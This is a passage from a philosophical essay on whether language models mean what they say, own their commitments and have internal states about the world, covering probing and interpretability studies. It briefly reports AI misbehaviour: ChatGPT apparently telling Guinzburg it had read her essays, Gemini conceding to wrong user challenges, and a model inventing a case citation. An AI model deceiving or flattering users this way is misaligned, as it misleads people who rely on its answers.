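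*AI Wellbeing* questions whether such experiences should be part of our account of belief. It notes that Schwitzgebel doesn't argue that an account that includes them explains more than one that mentions only how believers reason and act. Cappelen and Dever put consciousness aside because they think we can study how animals plan without first deciding which of them are conscious. That is a reasonable way to do research, but it doesn't answer Searle. He could accept every prediction that an interpreter makes about Claude and still say that Claude only behaves as if it had intentions. If ChatGPT quasi-intended Guinzburg to think that it had read her essays, she could use that quasi-intention to predict what it would tell her next, but Searle would deny that it had lied to her.

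## The view that meaning something requires answering for it

Suppose a father asks a chatbot how much of a children's medicine to give his daughter, and it answers "10 ml." The dose on the label for a child her age is 5 ml. When he points this out, the chatbot replies, "You're right, and I apologise for the mistake. The correct dose is 5 ml." The next day his wife opens a new conversation, asks the same question and gets "10 ml" again.

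If a pharmacist did this, the parents could ask her what her apology had been worth. Some philosophers think that the chatbot never apologised, or even claimed that the dose was 10 ml, because the parents can't hold it to what it says. On this view, someone is a speaker, rather than a producer of sentences, because other people can properly demand that she defend what she says, take it back or make up for it. An interpretationist who finds beliefs and intentions in the chatbot has not yet shown that people can properly make these demands of it.

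One can hold this view and still accept that the chatbot's answer was false. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea discusses a lawyer, Lee, whose brief cited *Matter of Bourguignon*, a case that a language model had made up. The citation looked like the name of a case, and anyone could search for the case and find that it didn't exist. But the model had no professional duty to check the citation, and a court could punish only Lee, a member of the bar who had submitted it without reading the case.

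Defenders of the view disagree about what a chatbot would need before it could answer for its words.

### Owning what one says

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, separates responding to norms from owning them. A system responds to a norm if it adjusts its output after breaking it. A speaker who owns a norm also recognises that it binds her and that the claim that broke it was hers. In one example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the chatbot mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. The user explains that he meant Paris, Texas, and the chatbot apologises and describes the Texan town. Leighton counts this as real participation in conversation, because the chatbot took up the question, dealt with the misunderstanding and corrected its answer, but does not think it owned the first answer.

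The apology to the father would be of the same kind. Post-training rewarded replies that admit errors, and the father's objection made such a reply probable. The exchange affected the rest of his conversation but not his wife's. Leighton describes a chatbot that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, accepts a correction and may repeat the error after a reset. Leighton infers that the chatbot never genuinely revised anything.

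The repetition is weaker evidence than it looks. A pharmacist with severe amnesia might be horrified on Monday to learn that she gave the wrong dose, apologise, and make the same mistake on Tuesday. We would stop her from dispensing medicines, but we wouldn't say she faked Monday's apology. And if Chalmers is right that each conversation has its own speaker, the mother was talking to a different speaker from the one that apologised, more like a colleague who had learned the dose from the same faulty textbook. Leighton's case must therefore rest on the first conversation, and on whether anything in it recognised the mistake as its own. Leighton thinks nothing did, because the model only produces probable text. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from how the model was trained.

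*Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models* (Tortoreto, 2026) makes ownership part of a theory of aboutness. The words on a road sign have derived intentionality and never change. A model keeps producing new sentences to suit new contexts, so Tortoreto calls its derived intentionality "dynamic". Original intentionality would require a subject that others can hold answerable for its commitments. Post-training does not create such a subject, since it only adjusts the model to other people's norms.

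Tortoreto compares what a model has learned with people's implicit beliefs. Both come from statistical patterns, are spread across many connections, and are hard to inspect. Suppose a manager has picked up the idea that mothers make unreliable employees, without ever putting it into words. If a colleague shows him that he keeps rating mothers lower, he has to answer for that idea. A model could have learned the same pattern, but on Tortoreto's account it would not have to answer for it.

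This helps to explain what a claim requires, but it seems too demanding as an account of aboutness. When a dog looks under the sofa for its ball, something in the dog seems to be about the ball, and that aboutness doesn't come from our interpretation. Yet the dog can't defend its opinion when challenged. Tortoreto's condition does have the advantage of depending on neither consciousness nor biology, so it leaves open the possibility that a machine with a different architecture could meet it.

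Piwek (2024) argues in *Are conversational large language models speakers?* that to speak is to take part in a social activity in which people judge each other's contributions and care how their own are judged. In July 2024 Piwek had two chatbots multiply two large numbers and then disputed the results. Gemini always conceded that he was right, even when he clearly wasn't. GPT-4o responded to each challenge by saying it would compute the product again. Piwek found both responses appropriate for a machine, but unlike those of a speaker who cares about what she has said.

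These were informal tests of chatbots that are now more than two years old, but they show why an apology alone proves little. If the father could have got the same apology by insisting on 50 ml, the chatbot was not treating its answer as a commitment. A chatbot that changed its answer when shown the label, but kept a correct answer when a user wrongly objected, would be much more like a speaker. It still might not care about being wrong, but it isn't obvious that a speaker has to. Passengers can hold a bored clerk to what he tells them about train times, even if he doesn't mind what any of them think of him.

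### Respect between speakers

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that today's language models cannot assert anything. The argument uses "assertion" in a narrow sense, for the way in which one person passes on knowledge to another by giving her word. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To assert something, one must be able to cooperate with one's hearer.
2. A cooperative speaker has *discursive respect* for her hearer. She gives proper weight to what he wants from the conversation when she decides what to say, and she acts accordingly.
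3. When a joint activity depends on cooperation, this respect calls for respect in return. Someone who benefits from it and gives none back is not doing his share.
4. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for us, we would owe it the same.
5. We don't. If you walk off while someone is in the middle of a sentence, you owe her an explanation or an apology. If you close the window while a chatbot is still writing, you owe it nothing.
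6. So chatbots don't have discursive respect. They can't cooperate in the relevant sense, and they can't assert.

Almotahari takes this idea of respect from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who points out that a boxer respects his opponent's left hook if he takes it into account in deciding what to do. One can similarly respect somebody's question without admiring the person who asks it.

Almotahari suggests that we owe chatbots no such respect because disrespect can't hurt them, whereas a person who is ignored may feel small. Some users do feel that they ought to be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who feel uneasy when a video game rewards them for mistreating a virtual dog, even though they know there is no dog. On this view, the father can close the window without a word after the chatbot apologises, though he couldn't treat a pharmacist that way.

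Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller asked why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers seem to learn the same thing in the same way. Almotahari answers that passengers can take the employee's word for it, because she is trying to get things right for them, whereas they rely on the computer much as they might rely on an accurate clock. Almotahari makes an exception for an employee who performs the task mindlessly. This exception covers the station employee who does not care whether anyone believes her, but she seems to mean what she announces.

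The argument is weakest where it infers what chatbots lack from what we owe them. Imagine a doctor whom nobody can offend. She listens to her patients, works out what they need to know and tells them. If one of them hangs up on her, she does not mind. She plainly takes her patients' questions seriously. If it is still wrong to hang up on her, that may be because it wastes her time or interrupts her work, and a chatbot's time cannot be wasted. Our freedom to close the chat window might therefore show only that our rudeness does not harm a chatbot. Almotahari could reply that respecting a question takes more than fitting one's answer to it, but we would then need a separate reason to think that chatbots lack whatever else is required.

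Young children raise another difficulty. Almotahari holds that very young children don't assert things in the narrow sense, because adults manage conversations with them and don't expect them to cooperate in return. Suppose a three-year-old tells her mother that the baby has swallowed a button. The mother learns something important, and the child surely means what she says. So even if Almotahari is right that chatbots can't assert, it doesn't follow that they can't mean anything.

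### Having something to lose

Other arguments start from the fact that speakers are living beings with purposes and worries of their own. The oldest source is Kant, who contrasted organisms with machines such as watches. A watch's purpose of showing the time comes from the watchmaker who arranged its parts. An organism forms and repairs itself. Even a single cell maintains the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and nobody else gave it the goal of surviving.

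A Kantian can combine this with the pragmatist idea that speaking is doing something for a purpose, such as warning or reassuring someone. If a chatbot is more like a watch than a cell, it has no purposes of its own, so it performs no speech acts and its apology isn't an attempt to put anything right. One test is whether we can distinguish a chatbot's malfunctions from deliberately bad answers. A pharmacist might give the wrong dose by accident or out of spite, but a chatbot seems able to give a wrong answer only by accident.

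But whether a trained model could give a wrong answer on purpose depends on how it works, and we can't learn how it works by classing it with watches. Nobody decides what each part of a language model will do in the way a watchmaker decides what each wheel will do. The Kantian can reply that the model still does nothing to keep itself in existence, but it is unclear why having a purpose in speaking should require an interest in survival. A soldier who no longer cares whether he lives can still warn others about an ambush.

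Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, develop a related argument from enactivism, an approach in cognitive science that explains minds through the activity of living bodies. A body is always breaking down and has to act to keep going. Dealings between people are also fragile. At a job interview, we have to manage our words, tone and posture together, and each thing we say creates something new to deal with. Birhane and McGann conclude that human language needs a body, participation with others and a precarious existence, and that language models have none of these. They think language is something people do, and that engineers mistakenly treat it as a finished thing they can extract from text.

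They compare chatbots to video games that create new landscape whenever the player approaches the edge of the map. The player never reaches the end, but if he walks up to a rock, its surface blurs because the game has no more detail to show. Similarly, a chatbot can always produce more text, but it cannot look at the things the text is about. If the father were unsure which spoon to use, he and the pharmacist could settle it by looking at the spoon together. This part of the argument is weaker now that many chatbots accept photographs. It is still true that the pharmacist has given medicine to actual people and has to live with what happens to them.

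Birhane and McGann also think that playing with a baby who can't yet talk, or perhaps even with a pet, is closer to minimal language than producing grammatical sentences is. Almotahari treats exchanges with very young children and pets as exceptions to normal conversation, because they involve no duty to reciprocate. All three deny that chatbots are speakers, but they have different requirements in mind. A baby has a great deal at stake but can't be held to anything, so vulnerability isn't enough to make someone answerable, whether or not it is necessary.

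The MIT professor Deb Roy thinks that meaning something requires answering for it. In his *Atlantic* essay *Words Without Consequence*, Roy (2026) worries that chatbots are training people to accept "words without ownership and meaning without accountability". He argues that our words are ordinarily tied to consequences because we can lose friends, money or our good name over them. In a passage quoted by MIT News, he says that such penalties presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse".

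On Roy's account, the chatbot's apology is empty because the chatbot has nothing to lose by making it. A pharmacist who admits that she doubled a child's dose may lose customers or even her licence. That risk gives her a reason to check the next dose carefully and gives the parents a reason to trust her. They can't count on a chatbot to fear consequences, but they could have other evidence that it is reliable.

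### The case for treating models as participants

Theories such as Brandom's, on which speakers keep track of each other's commitments, might seem to favour chatbots. Suppose that after the correction the father asks how much medicine his daughter would get from three doses. The chatbot will probably say 15 ml, not 30. If he asks why children get less than adults, it can say that the dose depends partly on body weight. Within the conversation, at least, it withdraws claims, gives reasons and works out what follows from its current answer. Someone who thinks that speaking consists of taking part in this practice has some reason to count the chatbot as a speaker.

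Leighton accepts part of this view, denying that models own commitments, but *Do LLMs Speak?* mainly aims to defend them as participants against theories that demand Gricean intentions or a particular causal history. The toddler discussed earlier means something without such intentions. Leighton also points out that when an official pronounces a couple married, the words marry them because of the official's role, not any private intention.

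Leighton also responds to the worry that a sentence can't be about the world if its producer doesn't answer for it. A map of Pittsburgh doesn't change when the city builds a new street, so someone has to revise it. Leighton proposes that a map or a sentence is about the world if people are entitled to treat it that way, within a practice where they can challenge it and give it up when observations count against it. The parents can check "10 ml" against the label and reject it. On this proposal, the practice as a whole has to be answerable to the facts, but not everything that produces a sentence within it does. That seems right about maps, and it would explain how the chatbot's answer could be false even though the chatbot isn't accountable for it.

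As anotherpanacea explains, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill go further and think that a model itself can acquire something important to meaning from the relations among its internal representations, such as those between *big* and *small* or *safe* and *dangerous*. It could then recommend a smaller coconut for the catapult that Bender and Koller's octopus could not make sense of.

Almotahari replies with an analogy from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Someone who can sort finished chess games into wins and draws, but doesn't know that players try to win, doesn't understand what winning is. Likewise, to understand what it is for a sentence to be true, one has to know how to aim at truth when making assertions. Almotahari argues that aiming at truth amounts to trying to get things right for one's hearers, which requires discursive respect. If models lack this respect, they don't understand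 truth, and it is hard to see how they could know what sentences mean. Almotahari thinks this should trouble inferentialists too, because they accept that a sentence's role in inference determines when it is true.

Almotahari offers this as a challenge, not a proof, and one step looks doubtful. People can know that assertions ought to be true without respecting anybody. Almotahari says as much about bullshitters, who understand why truth matters in conversation but don't care. Perhaps the difference is that a bullshitter is at least capable of caring. But we would need a further argument that nobody can know the rule without being able to care about the people it serves.

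The most practical reply is that developers can give the chatbot a shared memory. The mother got the wrong dose because nothing carried her husband's correction over to her conversation. With a shared memory, the chatbot might have told her, "5 ml. Yesterday I told your husband 10 ml, which was wrong." Leighton answers that owning an earlier statement takes more than retrieving it. The system would have to recognise the statement as its own, treat it as binding on what it says later, and take responsibility for any conflict between the two. Leighton thinks that in current systems a stored statement is only more text that affects which words come next. The same applies to written reasoning, since a model may reason its way to one answer to a moral dilemma and to the opposite answer in a new conversation, without any pressure to reconcile them.

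The reply to the mother would look like a small example of what Leighton asks for, but one example would prove little, since a template could produce it. If a system did this reliably and without prompting, and could explain why it had changed its mind, it would be harder to say what was missing. Leighton answers that the system would lack awareness of itself as bound by norms, and that this is a difference in kind. But on that view, no amount of good behaviour would be enough to show that a system owned its words.

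We also hold some speakers to their word under weaker conditions. A pharmacy chain that has promised a customer a refund still owes it after the employee who made the promise has left. The chain has no self-awareness, and its memory consists largely of files. Leighton could answer that the people who work there can read the files and accept that the promise binds the company. A chatbot with a memory would need either people to do this on its behalf, in which case the commitment is theirs, or the ability to do it itself.

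Parents hold a four-year-old to her promise to tidy up when she only half understands promising, partly because this is how she will learn. A defender of chatbots could say that users' corrections might do the same for a machine. So far the comparison is weak, because a child gradually takes over from her parents, remembering her promises without help and feeling bad when she breaks them, whereas the chatbot in our example did not retain the correction overnight. This objection applies to that chatbot but doesn't rule out every machine that people might build.

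### Correction and punishment

If Roy is right, a system that corrected all its mistakes would still not be accountable, because nothing bad could happen to it. But a dying woman who tells her sister where she hid their mother's ring is still making a claim, even though she has almost no future that anyone could make worse. If her sister says she has already looked there, the woman should think again or admit that she isn't sure. Roy could reply that the woman cares what her sister will think of her, or that she learned to speak during a life in which words had consequences. Both may be true, but neither makes the threat of a penalty essential to her claim.

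A penalty also isn't enough to show that anyone has made a claim. We can punish a dog for barking, and post-training makes a language model's low-scoring replies less probable, which is a little like a penalty. Punishing a speaker holds her to her words only if she can understand which words she is being punished for and why they were wrong.

Some sanctions don't require suffering. If a speaker can't defend what she says, others can stop taking her word for things. The parents could do this to the chatbot by never asking it about medicines again, but they could also stop using a faulty thermometer. Unlike the thermometer, a speaker can treat their objection as a reason to change what she says.

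This makes correction seem more basic than punishment, provided that the speaker does the correcting. A map does not correct itself when somebody revises it. The chatbot did better than the map, since it gave up "10 ml" in response to good evidence, but the change applied only to that conversation. The parents may well mind this more than the lack of remorse, because another family could get the same answer tomorrow. If the developer fixed the error for everyone, that would solve the medical problem, but the developer would have made the correction, not the chatbot.

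An apology is different. When the pharmacist apologizes, she tells the parents that she could have taken more care and regrets that she didn't, and they can forgive her or refuse to. They have nothing to forgive the chatbot for unless it was capable of taking care for their daughter's sake.

But a speaker can mean something even when we can't properly hold her to it. Suppose a man with severe delusions tells his doctor that the neighbours are poisoning him. The doctor takes what Strawson calls the objective attitude, treating him as someone to look after and not to blame for the false accusation. She may know that no evidence will persuade him to withdraw it, but he certainly means it. A defender of the view could say that he counts as a speaker because he used to be accountable, but someone who had been ill since childhood could mean the same thing. The view is more plausible if it is limited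 to acts that give other people a claim on the speaker, such as promising or giving one's word. On that narrower view, the chatbot never gave the father its word about the dose, but it could still have meant that the dose was 10 ml.

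## Whether a model's internal states are about the world

If the chatbot meant that the child's dose was 10 ml, something inside it was presumably about the medicine. We can't establish this from the chatbot's words, because they could get their meaning from the history of English even if nothing in the network was about anything except text.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of this problem in 1990. Suppose you know no Chinese and try to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters you look up is defined only by other strings. You could learn a lot about which strings go together without ever discovering that one of them stands for horses. Harnad was writing about programs that process symbols. Language models process vectors, the lists of numbers that make up their activations, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The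 Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that the same difficulty arises for vectors.

Linking the vector for "horse" to other vectors, a picture or an encyclopedia entry doesn't explain what makes the vector about horses unless we can also explain what makes the picture or the entry about horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for a connection between a state and the thing itself, which they call referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the relevant kind of grounding but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

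### Information, use and error

Naturalistic theories try to explain aboutness without assuming that anyone already has thoughts. According to Millière and Buckner, they have converged on two conditions that a state must meet to represent something:

- The state reliably carries information about that thing.
- The system uses this information to guide what it does.

Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire unless something uses it to detect fire. Certain cells in an animal's visual cortex meet both conditions. They become active when an edge is in front of the animal, and the rest of its brain uses their activity to find things such as food.

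A representation must also be capable of being wrong, and the two conditions don't explain how. Suppose flies cause a certain state in a frog's brain, which makes the frog snap at them. Occasionally a bee causes it too. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about flies or bees, so it isn't wrong when a bee causes it.

To call this a mistake, we need to know what the state is *supposed* to respond to. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that many philosophers think this depends on the state's function, which they usually understand as what it was selected for. If the frog's ancestors survived because the state led them to flies, the state's function is to indicate flies, and it misrepresents the bee. Learning can similarly give a state a function within one lifetime.

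*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the criteria for representation need not include the capacity for error. But that criterion is hard to drop here, because we want to know whether something in the chatbot was wrong about the dose or only caused it to print "10 ml".

### Testing for grammatical number

Researchers can test these conditions on a trained model. Consider "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are", not "is". A model might get this right because it represents the subject as plural, or by some cruder method. Millière and Buckner describe how one could find out:

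1. Record the model's activations on many sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural. Then train a probe, a small separate program, to tell from the activations which they are. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about number.
2. Remove this information from the activations while leaving the rest intact. If the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, it was using the information. Lasri and colleagues found this effect in 2022.
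3. Find a sentence with a singular subject for which the model wrongly predicts a plural verb. If the probe classifies the activations as plural, shift them towards singular. If the model now predicts a singular verb, this is evidence that it had misrepresented the number.

The second step matters because a probe can find information that the model never uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, had already warned that it is not obvious what a successful probe shows. Goldstein and Levinstein rely partly on probes to argue that models represent the world, so they need the interventions as well.

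The third step assumes that the state has the function of indicating number. The experiment can show that changing the state changes the verb, but we need a theory of functions to say that the original state was *wrong*. The theory is easy to apply here because tracking the subject's number helps a network predict the next token, so training would favour states that track it.

However, grammatical number is a feature of sentences. A model could represent it perfectly without representing a single key or cabinet.

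### A board the model never saw

The best-known attempt to find something beyond text in a model's internal states used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip the trapped discs to their own colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on about 20 million randomly generated games. They trained it to predict the next move using only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

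After training, only about 0.01% of the model's predicted moves were illegal, compared with 93% before. Li and colleagues showed that it hadn't simply memorised games by training another version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. That version still played those games with an error rate of 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, against roughly 26% for probes on an untrained network. These probes were themselves small neural networks, so they might have computed part of the board state themselves. But Neel Nanda and colleagues found that much simpler probes succeeded when trained to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from those of her opponent. The model had apparently organised the board by player instead of by colour.

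To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations to match a board with one disc flipped. They compared its predictions before and after the change with the moves legal on that board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12. The method also worked for arrangements of discs that no legal game could produce, so the model can't have been relying on similar games from its training data.

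Later work made this "world model" look less tidy. Millière and Buckner report evidence that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. One rule might apply only when someone has just played on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. There is no evidence that the model plays out possible games in advance to choose a winning move. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) found something similar in a model they trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. It gave almost perfect directions, but the street map that best fitted its routes included impossible streets, and it did much worse when they forced it to take detours.

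Neither theory of content nor ordinary usage requires an orderly map. A newcomer who knows a city only as a dozen separate routes still has beliefs about its streets. The bigger limitation is that the list of moves in Othello completely determines the position, so one could describe the model's board state as a summary of the text it has just read. That description wouldn't fit a model's answer to a question about the capital of Spain, because the text of the question doesn't determine the answer.

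Research on a commercial model comes closer to this kind of case. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found a pattern of activity associated with Texas in the steps between the prompt and the answer, although the prompt hadn't mentioned Texas. When they replaced this pattern with the corresponding one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

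This is good evidence that the model combined two facts rather than repeating a familiar sentence. But the researchers found the patterns using a second network that only approximates the model, and they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment also leaves open whether the pattern is about Texas or only about how people use the word "Texas", since changing the pattern would have much the same effect in either case.

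### Looking for truth

If a model had an internal state that indicated whether a sentence was true, we could use it to distinguish a lie from a mistake. For example, we might find out whether ChatGPT represented "I am actually reading them" as false when it wrote this to Guinzburg.

Researchers have tried to find such a state by training probes on the activations that true and false statements produce. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested two popular methods by giving the trained probes the negations of the same statements. Millière and Buckner report that the probes did worse than chance. This could happen if a probe ignores the word "not". If it classifies "Paris is in France" as true, it will also classify "Paris is not in France" as true, so the more often it was right about the original sentences, the more often it will be wrong about their negations. The probe may have learned to detect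 something that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

Newer probes work better on negated sentences. *Truth is Universal* (2024), by Bürger and colleagues, reports two directions in the activations of several models. One separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain "not", while the other reverses when a sentence is negated. Probes trained only on positive sentences mix the two. Separating them made it possible to distinguish true from false factual statements with 94% accuracy. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that changing activations along a direction they associated with truth could make a model treat false statements as true.

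These results answer the objection about negation, but a probe that detects what most people believe would also do well on uncontroversial facts. To tell whether a probe detects truth or common belief, we would need to test it on true sentences that most of the training texts deny.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a state that resembles belief. It should track the truth, be logically consistent, be readable by the same method across topics, and guide the model's output. A probe could find a state that meets the first three requirements but had no influence on what ChatGPT told Guinzburg.

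### How training could connect a state to the world

The philosopher Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that training a model to predict tokens could give its states the function of tracking the world. If a training text falsely states that the capital of Australia is Sydney, "Sydney" is still the correct prediction. Pretraining seems to select states for how well they track text, whether or not the text is accurate.

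Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that post-training can give a model's internal states a further function. Imagine a model that sometimes names Canberra as the capital of Australia and sometimes Sydney. If people rank its answers for accuracy, they will prefer "Canberra", and training will strengthen the internal states that make this answer more likely. If those states make it more likely because they carry information about the capital, training has selected them for carrying that information. If they later lead the model to give a false answer, they have failed in that function and so have misrepresented Australia.

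*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) holds that models meet the information condition through other people's writing, much as most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near any. It also suggests that if models are grounded at all, it is because people's use of words to refer to things has left traces in language.

The argument depends on what post-training selects. Raters can only reward answers they *think* are accurate. If they all believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney", and the states it strengthens might have the function of tracking what raters will accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't require a model to be accurate, since a state can have a function and often fail to perform it, but we still need to know which function it has. When raters look up the answers, their approval depends on the facts, which makes tracking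 the facts a more plausible function. The case is stronger still when the reward depends on whether a model's code works, because that doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that training on prediction alone can sometimes be enough for a model's internal states to be about the world. Othello-GPT was trained without human raters, but tracking the board helped it predict moves, so training may have selected some of its states because they tracked the board. They think this is most plausible in restricted domains with strict rules. Whether language models exploit similar correspondences with the world outside such domains remains controversial.

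#### Would a camera or a body help?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras or bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for connecting a model's words to the world. They ask us to imagine a *sensorigraph*, an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. A network trained on recordings from millions of people could learn to predict what comes next, including the sight of a horse and the sound of somebody saying "horse". It would still only be predicting recordings, as a language model predicts text. If prediction doesn't connect a language model's states to the world, richer recordings don't solve the problem by themselves.

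On their account, a robot body can help to ground a language model's internal states only if the robot's movements affect which of those states survive training. It isn't enough to attach a model to a robot so that it can translate spoken instructions into commands. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention some newer systems that do learn from a robot's movements, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the models of the company Physical Intelligence. Their training combines images and language with records of a robot's position and actions, and at least some of their states survive because they help the robot to do things successfully.

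#### Can identical models differ in what they represent?

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that this account places too much importance on a model's history. Even if a pretrained model were already so good that post-training left all its weights unchanged, the account implies that the model could gain the ability to refer to things. Since developers constantly copy and modify models, Søgaard thinks the account will lead to absurd differences between identical copies.

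Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar consequence. If an untrained network happened by luck to get the same weights as a trained one, they would say that its states were about nothing because those states had no functions. This is less absurd than it sounds, since a forged banknote can be physically indistinguishable from a real one and fail to be money only because of its history. A copy of a trained model differs from the lucky network because its weights result from the original's training.

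Søgaard's objection does show that history can't explain what a model can do now. Both networks would print "Canberra" in the same circumstances. To predict what a model will print, we should study its weights. We need its history only to say which of its states are errors.

### Meaning as conceptual role

In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill avoided the problem of connecting each state to an object by arguing that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, much as a chess piece is a bishop because of how it may move. We understand "justice" although it is unclear what it refers to, and "perpetual motion machine" although it refers to nothing. Their view suggests that a model could learn what words mean from text, because text contains plenty of evidence about how concepts are related.

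The relations between a network's vectors can correspond to relations between concepts. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give a well-known example from Word2Vec, a program from 2013 that assigned a vector to each word:

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Patel and Pavlick (2022) found a correspondence with something outside language, namely colour. They gave GPT-3 a few colour words with the numerical codes computers use for those colours, and it produced fairly good codes for colour words that weren't among the examples. This suggests that it had learned from text how the colours are related.

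A theory of conceptual roles must specify which relations determine a word's meaning. If all of them do, a model that learns one new fact about horses slightly changes the meaning of "horse" and of every word connected with it. Two people with different beliefs about horses would never mean the same thing by the word, so they couldn't disagree about horses. This is the problem of holism. A theory could count only the most important relations, such as the one between "horse" and "animal", but it is hard to identify these without already knowing what "horse" means.

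Another difficulty is that roles don't seem to determine what makes a sentence true. On Putnam's Twin Earth, "water" has the same role in people's thinking as it does here, but it refers to a different liquid. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly object that many networks of concepts are coherent, and something must determine which one fits our world. Even a close match with the world isn't enough for representation. We can match the seven days of the week with any seven objects without making the objects represent the days.

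Roles may be enough to give words like "and" their meaning, but "Madrid" seems to need a connection with the city as well. Ned Block, who developed a version of this theory in the 1980s, included connections with perception and action in a concept's role. That would help answer the objection, but a model trained only on text has no such connections in any straightforward sense.

It is also unclear whether a model's statistical connections can give its vectors the role of concepts. The word "salt" makes "pepper" likely, but salt on the table doesn't imply that there is pepper. To have the role of a concept, a vector would have to support inferences, such as from "There is a horse in the field" to "There is an animal in the field", and not just associations. Søgaard thinks it would be odd to deny that models make such inferences, given how well they do on tests of them. If that is right, conceptual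 roles can explain much of how models use words, even if they can't explain reference.

### From aboutness to speaking

Suppose that researchers find a state in Claude that carries information about Madrid, that Claude uses it to answer questions and plan journeys, and that training selected it for this purpose. On the naturalistic theories, the state would have original intentionality, meaning that it would be about Madrid whether or not anyone interpreted it that way.

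Brentano claimed that only mental phenomena have intentionality. If Claude's internal states are about the world, then either Claude has a mind or Brentano was wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say Brentano was wrong, because they hold that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. Searle held that a state with original intentionality must be capable of becoming conscious, and someone who agrees with him would instead reject the theory of content that implies Claude's states are about the world. The experiments can't settle this dispute, since both sides could accept all the results.

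The result would also explain only part of what Brentano had in mind. A state with the function of indicating a fly can be about a fly when none is there, which begins to explain how thoughts can be about what doesn't exist. But no state can carry information about unicorns, because there have never been any. A naturalist would have to explain the thought of a unicorn as built from states that represent real things, such as horses and horns.

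We might also be wrong about what the state in Claude represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models' representations may be partly alien to us, because training a model is so different from living a human life. A state that researchers label "Madrid" might track a mixture of the city, its football team and the Spanish government that no human concept matches. In ordinary conversations, its effects could be so similar to those of our concept of Madrid that nobody would notice the difference.

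Even if the label is right, it doesn't follow that Claude means anything by "Madrid is the capital of Spain". A cell in your visual cortex represents an edge without telling you that there is one. *The Vector Grounding Problem* accordingly doesn't claim that models know what they mean or perform linguistic acts. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by showing that a model is grounded if this isn't evidence that it understands language.

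If a model's internal states are about the world, we can reject the common argument that a chatbot can't mean anything because its states are only about tokens. We could also attribute some errors to the system itself, as well as to the words on the screen. If a state with the function of tracking the correct dose led the chatbot to wrongly print "10 ml", the system misrepresented the dose. But that state could have the same content whether the chatbot printed "10 ml" to inform the father, to please him or for no purpose at all.

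## Whether models form intentions and act on them

If the chatbot printed "10 ml" in order to inform the father, something in it was aimed at informing him and led it to print those words. We can't settle whether this happened just by asking it. Its training texts are full of people explaining what they meant, so it could give a convincing explanation even if it had meant nothing. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for states that function as intentions.

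### What an intention does

Suppose Nadia wants to tell her brother that his flight leaves from Terminal 2. Her intention does several things that we could look for in a machine:

- It comes before her words. She knows what she is going to tell him before she begins the sentence.
- It fixes what the words convey. If she had wanted to send him to Terminal 3, she would have said something else.
- It survives rewording. If he doesn't catch what she says, she can try "Not Terminal 1, the other one" or hold up two fingers.
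- It lets her notice mistakes. If "Terminal 3" slips out, she can correct herself, because that isn't what she meant to say.

The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention also closes off further deliberation. Once Nadia has decided to ring her brother at six, she stops considering whether to ring him and works out how. She rules out conflicting plans, such as a film at half past five. She may reconsider if something changes, but she doesn't constantly start over.

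A language model might be able to settle something in this way even though it computes new probabilities for every token. It can draw on its activations from earlier in the text, so an early choice could constrain everything that follows.

Nothing on this list is enough by itself to show that a system has intentions. The pins on a music box's cylinder are in place before the tune plays and determine every note, but a music box has no intentions. It also can't detect a broken pin or find another way to play the tune.

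### Planning a rhyme

Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They found patterns of activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

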